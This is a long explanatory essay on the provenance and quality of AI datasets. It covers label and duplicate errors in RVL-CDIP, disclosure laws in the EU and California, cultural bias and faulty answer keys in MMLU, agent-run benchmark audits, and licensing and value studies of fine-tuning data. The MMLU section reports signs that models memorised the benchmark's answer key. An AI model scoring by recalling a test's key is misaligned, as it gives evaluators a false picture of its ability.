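Larson and Leach attribute the duplicates to repeated scanning of the same paper. Standard forms probably matter at least as much, since the rate was 82% for product specifications and 4% for handwritten pages. The models they trained on RVL-CDIP were 1.8 to 4.2 points less accurate on test pages without a match than on pages with one. Most models that had never trained on it did about equally well on both groups, so the pages without a match were not simply harder.

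Lawyers stamp an identification code on each page they disclose, and 92% of the pages in a sample of 11,200 had one. Larson and Leach trained a classifier on features of the codes alone, such as their position, format and first digits. It chose the right category 69% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing. Pages with neighbouring numbers tend to be the same type, possibly because the companies filed similar documents together. In the handwritten category, 99.9% of the codes start with a 5.

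Erasing the codes lowered the accuracy of Donut, a public model, by 11 points. The audit's abstract reports this figure, but it is an extreme case. The image models trained for the audit lost 3 to 5 points, or at most 1 point if their training also included pages without codes. The models relied on the codes mainly for pages whose labels were wrong or doubtful. A model can use a code to predict the archive's label even when the page's content doesn't support it.

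The fifth and last problem is the documents' narrow range. They are nearly all scans of paper, concern one industry and date from before 2006. The auditors collected 1,002 newer documents from public records and the web. Image models trained on RVL-CDIP were 22 to 28 points less accurate on these, even though the new set included only clear examples and should have been easier. Correcting the training labels recovered 10 to 16 points, so a large part of the loss came from bad labels rather than the age or subject of the pages.

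The audit also measures how the choice of text-extraction software affects accuracy on RVL-CDIP. The dataset contains only images, so researchers who want the text must extract it with software of their choice. Switching from a free program to Amazon's raised accuracy by 4 to 8 points, while successive versions of a leading model differ by less than one point.

After Larson and Leach corrected the labels, erased the codes and left out the duplicated test pages, the 13 models they retrained scored 0.9 to 2.9 points higher than before. The wrong labels had lowered scores more than the duplicates and codes had raised them. Larson and Leach recommend that researchers keep using the benchmark, but in its cleaned form, because no other public benchmark of its size exists.

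### Does the origin predict the defects?

Larson and Leach conclude from their audit that an auditor can work out which defects to look for from how people assembled the corpus. Someone who knows how lawyers disclose documents would expect to find stamped codes and personnel files in RVL-CDIP. Likewise, an auditor of BookCorpus would expect duplicates, because a bookshop lists the same novel under several genres, and copyright notices, because e-books open with them.

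In both cases, though, the explanation came after the discovery, and it is easy to find a reason for a known defect. A better test would be to write down the expected defects of an unexamined corpus and then look for them. The rule is also little help in estimating how common a defect will be, since knowing that documents came from a tobacco lawsuit doesn't show whether 2% or 10% of their labels are wrong. Still, it is a quick way to decide where to look first, which matters when checking every label takes two years.

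Knowing a dataset's origin is not enough. RVL-CDIP's makers named the tobacco archive in 2015 and warned that its tags were sometimes missing or wrong. Researchers still kept competing over fractions of a point. Of 34 papers that Larson and Leach surveyed, 23 tested document classification only on RVL-CDIP.

### What developers must now disclose

Two laws now require some AI developers to describe their training data. One is the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content they trained on. They have to fill in a template, where they must name the large public datasets they used and the web domains they scraped most heavily. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls this template a "common minimal baseline". According to the law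 firm Slaughter and May, the duty began on 2 August 2025 and became enforceable a year later, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before the duty began.

California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers generative AI systems released since January 2022. According to the law firm Goodwin (2026), developers must post a "high-level" summary covering 12 kinds of information. The list in Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) includes the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, any copyrighted or personal material, whether the developer bought or licensed the data, how it cleaned the data, and when it collected the data. The law sets no penalties of its own, so the state would probably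 have to sue under its unfair competition law.

Compliance with the European law started slowly. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, a February 2026 paper by researchers at Trinity College Dublin and the Mozilla Foundation, reports that an exhaustive search had found five summaries by 12 January. Many providers were not yet late, because their older models had until 2027. The count also predates the Commission's power to impose fines, so it does not show how providers have responded to that threat.

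In California, OpenAI and xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, have both posted summaries of their training data. Popular AI found that the summaries describe the data in broad groups. OpenAI's groups are public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. An illustrator could not tell from such a summary whether Grok was trained on a particular drawing, and the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works.

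xAI is also trying to have the law struck down. It sued in December 2025, and a federal judge refused in March 2026 to suspend the law while the case continues. An appeals court heard xAI's challenge to that refusal on 18 November and had published no decision by 28 November, so the duty to disclose remains in force.

### Would a summary have exposed these problems?

Neither law would have covered the original cases. BERT and the first GPT date from 2018, and a program that only sorts documents is neither a generative system nor a general-purpose model. But suppose a developer had trained a new chatbot on both datasets and honestly made the disclosures California requires, naming each dataset's source.

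| Problem | What the summary would show |
|---|---|
| Authors' terms in BookCorpus | That the books were under copyright and the developer had no licence, but not what the authors' terms said |
| Duplicate books | Probably nothing, since the developer would repeat the figure of 11,038 |
| Too much romance | Nothing, unless the developer chose to list genres |
| Social Security numbers in RVL-CDIP | That the pages contained personal information, if the developer knew |
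| Wrong labels, near-copies and stamped codes | Nothing directly, though the source would be a clue |
| Pages from one industry and period | The source, from which a reader could work this out |

A summary would therefore have helped most with permission, and much less with errors the developer had not noticed, because both audits needed the files themselves. Bandy and Vincent got theirs only because of a security hole. A real summary might not mention BookCorpus, since a developer could count its fewer than a billion words of novels under "public material".

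Outsiders also have trouble checking whether a developer's list is complete. In a copyright case against Meta, the company identified only nine magazine issues from a 17-year period that it had used for training. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* quotes the judge as saying that such a low number "seems rather fanciful to me". The plaintiffs could at least question Meta in court, but ordinary readers of a summary cannot.

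### Why developers object to saying more

xAI's main argument is that its choice of data is a trade secret. In its lawsuit, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), it calls datasets "valuable precisely because they are not public". It adds that even a partial list of sources could show rivals what to collect, and that forcing it to give up such secrets amounts to taking its property without compensation. It also argues that the law is too vague and compels it to speak, in violation of the First Amendment.

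California's lawyers reply that the law requires only general descriptions and that xAI has not named one specific secret it would have to reveal. The judge who refused to suspend the law similarly criticized xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). The Knight Institute's brief supporting the law, *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), argues that the public needs this information to make informed decisions, and that courts should be less strict about rules requiring accurate facts about a product. Legal experts told Transformer, for *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, that a ruling for xAI might also undo other AI disclosure laws.

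Protecting trade secrets is a weak reason to withhold summaries as general as the ones xAI and OpenAI have posted, since a rival learns little from the words "public internet data". It is a much stronger reason to withhold disclosures that would have exposed the problems in BookCorpus and RVL-CDIP, such as a full list of works or a copy of the files. Developers could partly answer that objection by letting auditors inspect the data in confidence.

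Publishing the files can also harm people whose information they contain. Anyone who downloaded the original RVL-CDIP received more than two thousand Social Security numbers. Larson and Leach could release a safer copy only because people had searched the original's pages by hand, and nobody can do that for a corpus of several billion web pages.

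## GLUE and MMLU: whose knowledge counts as general ability

A high score on RVL-CDIP is evidence that a program can sort office papers by type. Companies and researchers have drawn much larger conclusions from other benchmarks. In January 2021 Microsoft announced that its language model DeBERTa had outscored people on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tests, and called this "an important milestone toward general AI".

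GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation) appeared in 2018, and SuperGLUE was its harder successor. GLUE's tasks include judging whether a sentence is grammatical, whether two sentences mean the same thing, and whether one sentence follows from another. A public leaderboard ranks models by their average score.

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) describes how GLUE's makers chose its tests. The makers informally asked colleagues for ideas and got 30 proposals. They dropped the ones that had licensing problems or awkward formats, and the ones that existing models already handled too well. That left eight or nine problems that language researchers found interesting at the time and could easily share. But once papers reported a single average as a measure of "general language understanding", readers could compare two models without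 thinking about what the tests contained.

### The argument, premise by premise

Raji and colleagues argue that no benchmark dataset can measure a general ability. Their title comes from a Sesame Street book in which Grover the Muppet visits a museum of everything in the whole wide world. It has a Carrot Room and a Tall Hall, and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

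1. A score is evidence of an ability only if the test items represent that ability, a requirement known as construct validity. For a general ability, the makers would have to choose tasks systematically or from a theory of what the ability consists of.
2. GLUE's makers did neither. Their tests leave out pragmatics (how context changes what a sentence means) and do not properly cover negation.
3. The tests mix knowledge of English with knowledge of the world. The first is fairly self-contained, but the second has no limit, so a fixed list of questions cannot cover it.
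4. The texts also reflect particular people. GLUE tests English, and largely American English, rather than language as such.
5. Researchers nevertheless treat the score as the field's target and neglect whatever it leaves out, while companies use it to advertise products.

They conclude that a bigger benchmark would not help, just as the museum would not improve with more rooms.

The premises about GLUE are well supported, but they don't establish the conclusion. A test can measure an ability without covering all of it. A driving examiner, for example, learns something about how a person drives in general from half an hour on a few streets. With GLUE, however, nobody knows how to draw a fair sample. A pollster can start from a list of voters, but there is no list of everything that counts as understanding language, so nobody can say how typical GLUE's tests are.

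Other evidence could partly fill that gap, such as whether models that do well on GLUE also do well elsewhere. BERT did well on GLUE before Google used it in its search engine. This is one success chosen in hindsight, but it suggests that GLUE measured something useful.

### What a shared yardstick is good for

Defenders of benchmarks usually argue that a limited common test still speeds up research. In the 1980s Fred Jelinek at IBM and Charles Wayne at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, promoted what became the Common Task Framework. Competitors in speech recognition or machine translation trained on the same public data and sent their programs to a neutral referee for scoring. Researchers who had been getting new results twice a year could now test an idea every hour. According to the US standards agency, nobody could make an informed comparison between face recognition methods until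 a shared database arrived in the 1990s.

Shared datasets also spare poorer groups the cost of collecting and labelling data, as ImageNet did. They let a field agree on what counts as progress without waiting for slower judgements such as peer review.

Raji and colleagues accept that benchmarks are useful but object to the word "general". The early competitions tested jobs such as transcribing speech, so anyone could compare the test with the job, but "language understanding" is not a job in that sense. They recommend benchmarks for concrete tasks, along with methods such as error analysis and sets of items that each test one skill. These show where a system fails but do not produce the single ranking that made GLUE convenient.

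### How few datasets researchers use

The count of dataset use on the website Papers With Code comes from *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021). Facebook's researchers ran the site, but anyone could add to it. When Koch and colleagues downloaded its catalogue in June 2021, it listed 4,384 datasets. They grouped papers by task, such as face recognition or sentiment analysis, and also examined how unevenly researchers spread their work within each task.

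For each task they calculated a Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income. If researchers used dataset i a total of xᵢ times, n is the number of datasets and x̄ is the average number of uses, then

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

They multiplied this by n / (n − 1) to correct for small samples. The result is 0 if researchers use every dataset equally and 1 if they use only one. Suppose a task has four datasets, and papers use one of them 70 times and the others 10 times each. The differences add up to 360, and 2n²x̄ is 2 × 16 × 25 = 800, so G is 0.45, or 0.60 after the correction. The median across tasks in 2020 was also 0.60.

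Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.113 since 2015, after adjusting for the size and age of each task. The evidence for a rise is weakest in language processing, GLUE's field, where the estimated change was smaller and its direction depended on the statistical model.

Researchers also often borrow datasets made for other tasks. In half of the computer vision tasks, borrowed datasets made up at least 71.9% of dataset use, compared with at least 27.4% in half of the language tasks. Only 7.49% of papers on image generation tested their models on a dataset made for that task.

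More than half of 43,140 recorded uses involved datasets from twelve institutions, which Koch and colleagues describe as elite and mostly Western. The researchers credited each dataset to the institution of its paper's last author. In face recognition, four of the eight leading datasets had been funded entirely by companies, the US military or the Chinese government.

The catalogue linked a paper to a dataset if the paper mentioned the dataset's name several times, so the counts do not separate training from testing. Concentration is not necessarily a fault, because a field needs some agreement on what to measure and few institutions can afford to build a large dataset.

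### Where MMLU's questions came from

The best models passed the human score on GLUE within a year and roughly matched people on SuperGLUE about a year after its release. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, took this as a sign that the tests were missing important parts of language understanding, since models were still far worse than people overall. They responded with MMLU, a much larger test of 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects.

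Graduate and undergraduate students collected MMLU's questions by hand from free sources online. Many were practice questions for American exams, including the Graduate Record Examination, the medical licensing examination and the bar exam. The high school psychology questions resemble those of Advanced Placement, a programme of college-level courses in American high schools. Other questions in the benchmark came from university courses and from material for readers of Oxford University Press books.

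What MMLU counted as knowledge therefore depended partly on which material was free and plentiful. MMLU has separate subjects for US history, European history and US foreign policy, but only one, world history, for the rest of the world. The law and accounting questions are based on American rules. In "Moral Scenarios", models must judge whether an action is wrong by "moral standards in the US".

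Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that the test measures "arbitrary real-world *text* understanding" and that a model would have to be "well-rounded" to succeed. Random guessing scores 25%. The largest version of GPT-3 scored 43.9%, and crowdworkers scored 34.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert accuracy at 89.8%, using top candidates' scores on real exams where available and educated guesses elsewhere.

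### How much of it is American

For *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) had 200 people review 2,850 MMLU questions, 50 from each subject. At least three people reviewed each question. A question counted as culturally sensitive if at least half of its reviewers thought that answering it required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. By this measure, 792 questions, or 28%, were culturally sensitive.

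The introduction to *Global MMLU* says that 28% of the sampled questions need knowledge of Western cultures, but that figure covers local knowledge of any kind. The detailed results allow a better estimate. Of the 792 questions that make up the 28%, about 45% needed cultural knowledge, and 86.5% of the culture labels were "Western", so roughly 11% of the whole sample needed specifically Western cultural knowledge. Most of the other questions in the 792 needed regional knowledge, and 84.9% of the region labels were for North America or Europe. Adding the questions about those two regions brings the share to about 24% of the sample. Among the questions about Western culture, 73.9% concerned the United States.

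These shares depend on a broad definition, since the reviewers' guidelines counted logical fallacies as cultural knowledge and miles and pounds as regional knowledge. But the sample also gave every subject equal weight, which underrepresents Moral Scenarios, one of MMLU's largest subjects, where every sampled question was culturally sensitive. In the humanities, 442 of 650 questions needed local knowledge, compared with 23 of 950 in science, technology and mathematics.

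One accounting question asks when a sale carries an "implied warranty of fitness for a particular purpose" under the UCC, the Uniform Commercial Code of American states. The four options are:

- The buyer has a particular purpose and relies on the seller's judgement.
- The buyer has a particular purpose and the seller is a merchant in such goods.
- The seller knows the purpose and knows that the buyer is relying on the seller's judgement.
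- The seller knows the purpose and is a merchant in such goods.

The third option is right under the code because the warranty depends on what the seller knows about the buyer's reliance. English law has a similar rule, but it applies to people who sell in the course of business and presumes that the buyer relied on the seller unless the circumstances show otherwise. An accountant trained in London could sensibly choose the fourth option.

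This question is a fair test of American accounting, and it names the code it refers to. It becomes misleading when a developer translates it into Hindi and reports the result as a measure of how well a model serves Hindi speakers. Developers have used translations of MMLU this way for many languages. *TurkishMMLU* (2024) instead uses questions from Turkish high school material, including Turkish literature and "religion and ethics", so its local assumptions are ones that Turkish students learn.

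Singh and colleagues also ranked 14 models separately on the culturally sensitive questions and on the rest, and compared each ranking with the one for the full sample. Averaged over languages, models moved by a total of 7.3 places on the sensitive questions and 3.7 on the others. They take this as evidence that cultural content distorts rankings. But the other questions make up 72% of the full sample, so a ranking based on them was bound to resemble the full ranking more closely. Repeating the comparison with 792 questions drawn at random would have shown how much movement to expect by chance.

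### Wrong answers in the key

For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024), 14 experts checked 100 questions from each MMLU subject, going back to the original source where they could find it. More than 9% of these questions had an error. After adjusting for the size of each subject, Gema and colleagues estimate that 6.49% of all MMLU questions have an error.

"Are We Done with MMLU?" sorts the faults in MMLU's questions into five types: an unclear question, unclear options, no correct option, more than one correct option, and a wrong answer in the key. Many faults arose when people or software copied the questions. In college chemistry, the end of a long question sometimes became option A, which pushed the last option off the list. One econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that is missing. Virology was the worst subject, with faults in 57% of the questions and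 a wrong answer in the key for about a third.

A formal logic question shows how such an error works. According to the key, (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C is correct and F ∧ L ∧ ¬C is not, where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". The two formulas are equivalent, since both are true only when F and L are true and C is false. A model that chooses the second therefore loses a mark for a correct answer. The key may follow a convention in some logic textbooks that requires brackets around every pair. A student with the textbook would know this rule, but the benchmark doesn't include it with the question.

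Some faults also skew the test culturally. Many of the law questions do not say that they concern American law, and Gema and colleagues count such missing context among the hardest errors to catch.

Faulty questions can change rankings, though the most dramatic example rests on small differences in score. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B rose from 16th to first in virology when only the sound questions were counted. Its original score was 57%, and the leaders had 60%. Only 43 of the sampled virology questions were sound, so its new lead over the models that scored 91% is a single question.

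The overall error rate matters more for high scores. A model that answered every sound question correctly but lost every faulty one would score about 93.5%. A higher score could mean the model had guessed well or memorised the answer key. Gema and colleagues found hints of memorisation in law and formal logic, where models matched the key about as often on faulty questions as on sound ones, and sometimes more often.

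### What developers report in 2026

MMLU is now largely saturated, meaning the strongest models score too close to the maximum to be told apart, and developers report harder tests. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) collected the benchmarks in the headline tables of five model releases from March and April 2026: Anthropic's Opus 4.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and one each from the Chinese companies Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax. They kept benchmarks that at least two releases reported and added others from the 2025 NeurIPS conference. The resulting 168 benchmarks do not include MMLU.

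An AI agent running on Opus 4.7 then downloaded each benchmark and read each task's instructions, files and grading rules. It recorded a major fault if competent people with only the instructions could not reliably produce a passing answer. The eight benchmarks below came out separately from the NeurIPS collection, so they must have come from the releases.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Audited | Major fault |
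|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 198 | 3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software problems | 500 | 4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | Jobs on a computer's command line | 89 | 6% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Longer software tasks | 731 | 12% |
| MMMU-Pro | University-level questions with pictures | 501 | 12% |
| OSWorld-Verified | Using desktop programs | 369 | 16% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many subjects | 500 | 27% |
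| GDPval | Professional work, such as reports | 220 | 36% |

Several of these benchmarks give a model a job instead of an exam question, which is closer to what Raji and colleagues recommended. But these jobs can be faulty in new ways. The instructions may require a program that isn't installed, or the grader may reject a correct solution because it differs from the one the job's author expected.

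Across all 168 benchmarks, the agent found major faults in 25.7% of 34,285 tasks. That figure is only a rough guide. Human reviewers checked 56 of the major faults it reported in 12 of the release benchmarks, and they fully agreed with 73% and at least partly agreed with 91%. The agent also found only 14 of the 21 problems that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had independently corrected, even though it had records of models attempting the tasks.

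The high rate for safety benchmarks, 42.2%, needs particular caution because they include BenchmarkCards, a collection of standardised documentation for benchmarks. The agent found major faults in 197 of the collection's 200 "tasks", probably because the method does not suit such material. The combined rate for the eight benchmarks in the table is about 15%.

OpenAI's experience supports the audit on one point. The company stopped using SWE-bench Verified internally and published two of its tasks as examples of unreliable grading, both of which the agent had flagged without seeing OpenAI's post. When Wang and colleagues excluded the faulty tasks, average scores rose by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, and some models changed rank.

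### Spelling, dates and places

The written conventions in a benchmark can show whose habits it treats as normal, which an audit for faults does not. In *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) searched 11 text benchmarks, including MMLU, for spellings, dates, times and units that differ between countries. They classed "color", "April 21", "7 pm" and "miles" as American-centred, and "colour", "21 April", "19:00" and "kilometres" as other conventions. The American-centred share of matches ranged from 62.4% in MedQA, a medical benchmark, to 94.4% in TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions.

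These shares cover only the items that contained one of the forms, which were 26.6% of items in MMLU and only 7.6% in TruthfulQA. The classification is also crude, since people in Britain and India also write "7 pm" and American scientists use metric units. When spellings are excluded, the other conventions were in the majority in three benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU.

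Spelling and date conventions can affect scores when a program compares a model's written answer with the key. Nayeem and Rafiei took correct answers from DROP, a reading test, and changed only the spelling or the order of the date. Under DROP's exact-match rule, eight of the 12 altered answers scored zero. DROP's other measure, which gives partial credit, still gave the reordered dates full marks. Twelve answers are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they are enough to show that a model can lose a point for writing "colour". MMLU avoids this problem because models answer with a letter.

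They also counted the countries named in the captions of five image datasets. The United States came first in four of them, with 13.6% to 21.2% of the captions they could match to one country. Iceland came first in CC12M, which may reflect travel photography or the matching software more than the web as a whole. A country's share of captions tracked its share of the world economy, with an average correlation of 0.78, though this calculation left out countries with fewer than a million people, including Iceland. Developers use such collections mainly for training, so the result is weak evidence of what benchmarks test.

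Two annotators scored the documentation of all 16 datasets. In every case it clearly identified the sources of the material and included some statement about intended users or uses, but it never specified those users or uses in a form that others could check. The scoring was strict, and it is not obvious what a benchmark's makers would have to publish to get full marks. MMLU still illustrates the gap, because Hendrycks and colleagues named the American exams they drew on but did not say that a high score might mean less to a lawyer in Nairobi than to one in New York.

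## Fine-tuning datasets: copied sources and the values in preference labels

A language model trained only on web text tends to continue a question instead of answering it. Developers therefore train it further on a much smaller collection of material, a stage known as fine-tuning or post-training. They use several kinds of data:

- Example answers pair an instruction with a good response, which the model learns to imitate.
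- Preference data contains a prompt with two responses and records which one an annotator, or sometimes another model, preferred. Developers often train a second model to predict these choices and use its ratings as a reward. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).
- Problems with checkable solutions, mostly in mathematics and programming, allow software to reward the model whenever its final answer is right. This is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

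According to *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), developers typically begin with example answers and move on to preferences.

### How the origins vanish

Copying existing answers is much cheaper than writing thousands of good new ones. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* notes that many instructions are benchmark items put into templates. For example, a test item about whether one sentence follows from another becomes the instruction "Does the first sentence imply the second?" with the answer "yes". Another team may merge the result with ten other sets, have a model reword the questions, and release everything under a new name. *OpenDataArena* (2025) finds that most new open datasets for fine-tuning recycle older ones this way and that data made from scratch is scarce. If each team credits only the collection it downloaded, the earlier sources drop out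 of the record. Rewording also removes the exact phrases someone could have searched for to find those sources.

In *Tracing the Roots*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2026) traced the ancestry of 83 popular datasets by having AI agents read their documentation and follow every named source backwards. They found 430 datasets with 971 links between them, though the agents could find only documented sources. Some datasets included the same source more than once. Exact duplicates made up 46% of open-instruct-v1 because the older Self-Instruct dataset had been included by several routes. Caco-1.3M contained 38% of the questions in the Omni-MATH benchmark, although its makers had never added that benchmark themselves.

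### Missing and wrong licences

A licence is easy to lose in this copying. Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Data Provenance Initiative*, audited 44 collections of fine-tuning data comprising 1,858 datasets. Longpre, Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2024) later published the audit in a journal as *A large-scale audit of dataset licensing and attribution in AI*. For each dataset, the auditors took these steps:

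1. They gathered every licence listed on the code site GitHub, on Papers With Code and on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing datasets and models. They also checked the dataset's paper and the collection that included it.
2. They looked for a licence that the dataset's own makers had given to the data, as opposed to the accompanying code.
3. They recorded the type of licence, or "unspecified" if they found none.
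4. They noted whether it allowed commercial use, required credit, or had a share-alike clause, which requires anything adapted from the data to carry the same licence. If a dataset had several licences, they used the strictest terms.

They also had volunteers read about 500 papers to find where the text had originally come from.

| Share of the 1,858 datasets | GitHub | Hugging Face | Papers With Code |
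|---|---|---|---|
| Site listed no licence | 72% | 69% | 70% |
| Site's category matched the auditors' | 43% | 35% | 54% |
| Site "too permissive", as the audit counts it | 29% | 27% | 16% |
| Site listed a licence and it was too permissive | 9% | 16% | 2% |

The auditors themselves found no licence for 31% of the datasets. The last two rows differ because the audit treats a blank entry as too permissive if the makers had restricted use. The last row, calculated from the audit's counts, leaves those blanks out. A wrong label can mislead even a careful developer, whom a blank would at least warn. Of the 432 datasets that the auditors classed as non-commercial or academic-only, 122 had a label on Hugging Face that allowed commercial use. Mahari and colleagues think that contributors often mistook a project's code licence for a licence to its data.

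The number of restricted datasets depends partly on a legal judgement. OpenAI's terms of use forbid using its models' output to develop competing models, and the auditors counted those terms as a non-commercial licence. Those terms made up 12.3% of all licences recorded. It is disputed whether they bind someone who only downloads the output from a third party. The auditors also accepted the dataset makers' licences without establishing whether the makers had the right to grant them.

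*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced licences through 232,270 chains, each running from a dataset to a model trained on it and then to an application using that model. In 62.3% of the chains, at least one of the three had no declared licence. Among the fully labelled chains, 15,678 began with a share-alike dataset, but only 739 (4.7%) still had a share-alike label at the application. Permissive licences, which impose few conditions, were kept in 95.1% of cases. These licences usually require copies to keep the licence text, but *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found the complete text in only 3.5% of datasets with a permissive label.

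Popular models dominate the chain counts. One small model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, has 21 declared training datasets and 1,656 applications, which could produce 34,776 chains, or 15% of the total. The study also left out most models because only 7.1% of those on Hugging Face declare their training data.

A lost licence label does not prove that anyone broke the law, because it is unsettled whether a model counts as an adaptation of its training data. Jewitt and colleagues describe *Bartz v. Anthropic*, in which a federal court held that training on books was fair use but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. A licence label can also be wrong from the start. The pirated book collection Books3 circulated under the permissive MIT licence, although the books' authors and publishers had granted no such rights.

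### Tracing 1.45 million maths problems

Comparing the items themselves can uncover sources that no documentation mentions. In May 2026, Huang, Liu and colleagues did this in *RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them* for 13 datasets of maths problems with checkable answers and five older collections. They aimed to trace each problem to its "atomic source", the competition, website, book or other place where somebody first collected or wrote it.

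1. They read 30 to 50 items from each dataset and worked out how to strip away its formatting and added instructions, leaving only questions and answers.
2. They turned each question into a 40-character code, which is the same whenever the text is identical. They then went through the datasets in order of release and recorded every place where each code appeared.
3. For unmatched questions, software looked for others with a similar meaning, and the researchers judged the candidates one by one.
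4. If more than 1% of the questions remained unexplained, they studied the leftovers for clues to a missing source, added it and repeated the search.

The final collection has 1,450,827 entries from 20 sources, and only 4,074 entries could not be traced to a source. Chinese school exercises, olympiad problems and one set of synthetic problems supplied 54% of the total. The 18 datasets list about 3.7 million items in all, so the average question appears roughly two and a half times. Some of this repetition is deliberate, since two of the datasets are successive versions of NuminaMath.

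The tracing is less complete than it appears from these figures. For about 38,000 entries, the named source seems to be only the fine-tuning dataset where the problem first appeared. Tracing a problem to a source such as a web forum also doesn't show who wrote it. The work required extensive manual checking, and the researchers could follow only a few branches back to about 2014.

NuminaMath, a collection from 2024, includes Chinese school exercises. The makers of Eurus-2-RL-Data rewrote NuminaMath's multiple-choice questions as open ones, because a model can guess a letter without doing the maths. For example, "Which number is prime? (A) 21 (B) 23 (C) 27 (D) 33" might become "Which of the numbers 21, 23, 27 and 33 is prime?" The rewritten question has a different code, so only the search by meaning can connect it to the original. Many later datasets copied the rewritten questions. If their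 makers credited only Eurus, a reader wouldn't know that some of the questions came from school exercises.

Huang and colleagues also compared the datasets with 14 maths benchmarks and found 36,148 items that were at least 90% similar to a test question, or about 2.5% of the 1.45 million entries. The count may include the same question from several datasets, and it leaves out many weaker matches, including reworded multiple-choice questions. Some dataset makers had added whole benchmarks, such as Omni-MATH, to their training data.

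A training set can match a test without anyone having copied the test. In one of the paper's examples, a problem in the training set Big-Math resembles one in IMO-AnswerBench, which came out months after Big-Math. The benchmark's makers probably adapted an older competition problem. Either way, a model trained on Big-Math has trained on a problem similar to that test question.

### What preference labels reward

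Tracing an item's source does not show what the item encourages a model to do. In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) tried to measure the human values in fine-tuning data. They searched nine journals, mostly in philosophy, for papers on "human value", assigned each paper a value based on its main theme, and grouped the values into seven categories. Five researchers then assigned one value to each of 6,501 items from a preference dataset released by Anthropic.

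| Value | Items | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Information seeking, for immediate use | 2,403 | 37.0% |
| Wisdom and knowledge, for understanding | 1,999 | 30.7% |
| Duty and accountability | 619 | 9.5% |
| Civility and tolerance | 495 | 7.6% |
| Empathy and helpfulness | 396 | 6.1% |
| Well-being and peace | 386 | 5.9% |
| Justice, human and animal rights | 203 | 3.1% |

Obi and colleagues used these labels to train a classifier, which was right about 80% of the time but did worse on empathy and well-being. They ran it on the full Anthropic dataset and on two others. WebGPT Comparisons, from OpenAI, contains questions with pairs of answers, and Alpaca GPT-4 contains example answers written by GPT-4. Knowledge was the most common value in all three, at 34%, 78% and 67% respectively. Justice was the least common, at 1.8%, 0.04% and 0.17%. They conclude that such datasets underrepresent prosocial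 and democratic values.

However, the paper's own examples suggest the labels mostly record what people asked about. A question about buying a slave counts towards justice, although the reply only asks whether the user is sure. In another item, somebody asks how to make society worse for women, and the preferred reply suggests calling them "Wombo". Obi and colleagues cite this reply as unethical, but it still counts towards civility and tolerance.

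A model trained on a preference dataset learns from the difference between the preferred reply and the rejected one. The study found almost no difference in values between them. Knowledge made up 33.84% of the preferred items and 33.71% of the rejected ones, and justice made up 1.76% of both. However, the study's method was unlikely to detect a difference. Both versions of an item contain the same conversation up to the final reply, and the classifier processed at most 128 tokens, so in a long conversation it may not have reached that reply. For WebGPT, the researchers classified only one of the two answers to each question. The figures therefore don't show which values annotators rewarded.

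The result also depends heavily on the taxonomy. Two of the seven categories concern seeking knowledge, and together they account for 68% of the hand-applied labels. Because each item gets only one value, a question about where to get a flu vaccination counts as information seeking and not as well-being. Allowing several values per item, or sorting questions by subject, would reveal more concern for health in the same conversations. The five annotators applied the categories consistently, with an agreement score of 0.85 out of 1 on a trial set of 200 items, but another set of categories might have been applied just as consistently and given a different ranking. A better study of preferences would label how the two replies differ, for instance whether the preferred reply was the more cautious or the more accurate one.

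### Safety data in Hausa, Swahili and French

Developers also need examples of abusive language and harmful requests to train and test models. In *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) audited 20 such datasets in August 2026. They assessed each language separately, because a description of a whole collection may be wrong about one of its languages. They checked the descriptions against the papers' methods sections, and then against the released files where they could.

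Two of the African resources were less local than their reputations suggested. TukaBench is a set of harmful prompts that its makers wrote in English and translated by machine, and that native speakers then corrected. Descriptions of it implied that speakers of African languages had composed the prompts. Experts wrote only the English starting material for UbuntuGuard, a set of synthetic conversations known for its expert authors. Both papers state this openly, so the error was in other people's summaries. The released version of TukaBench also had only 300 Hausa items, compared with 986 in the paper.

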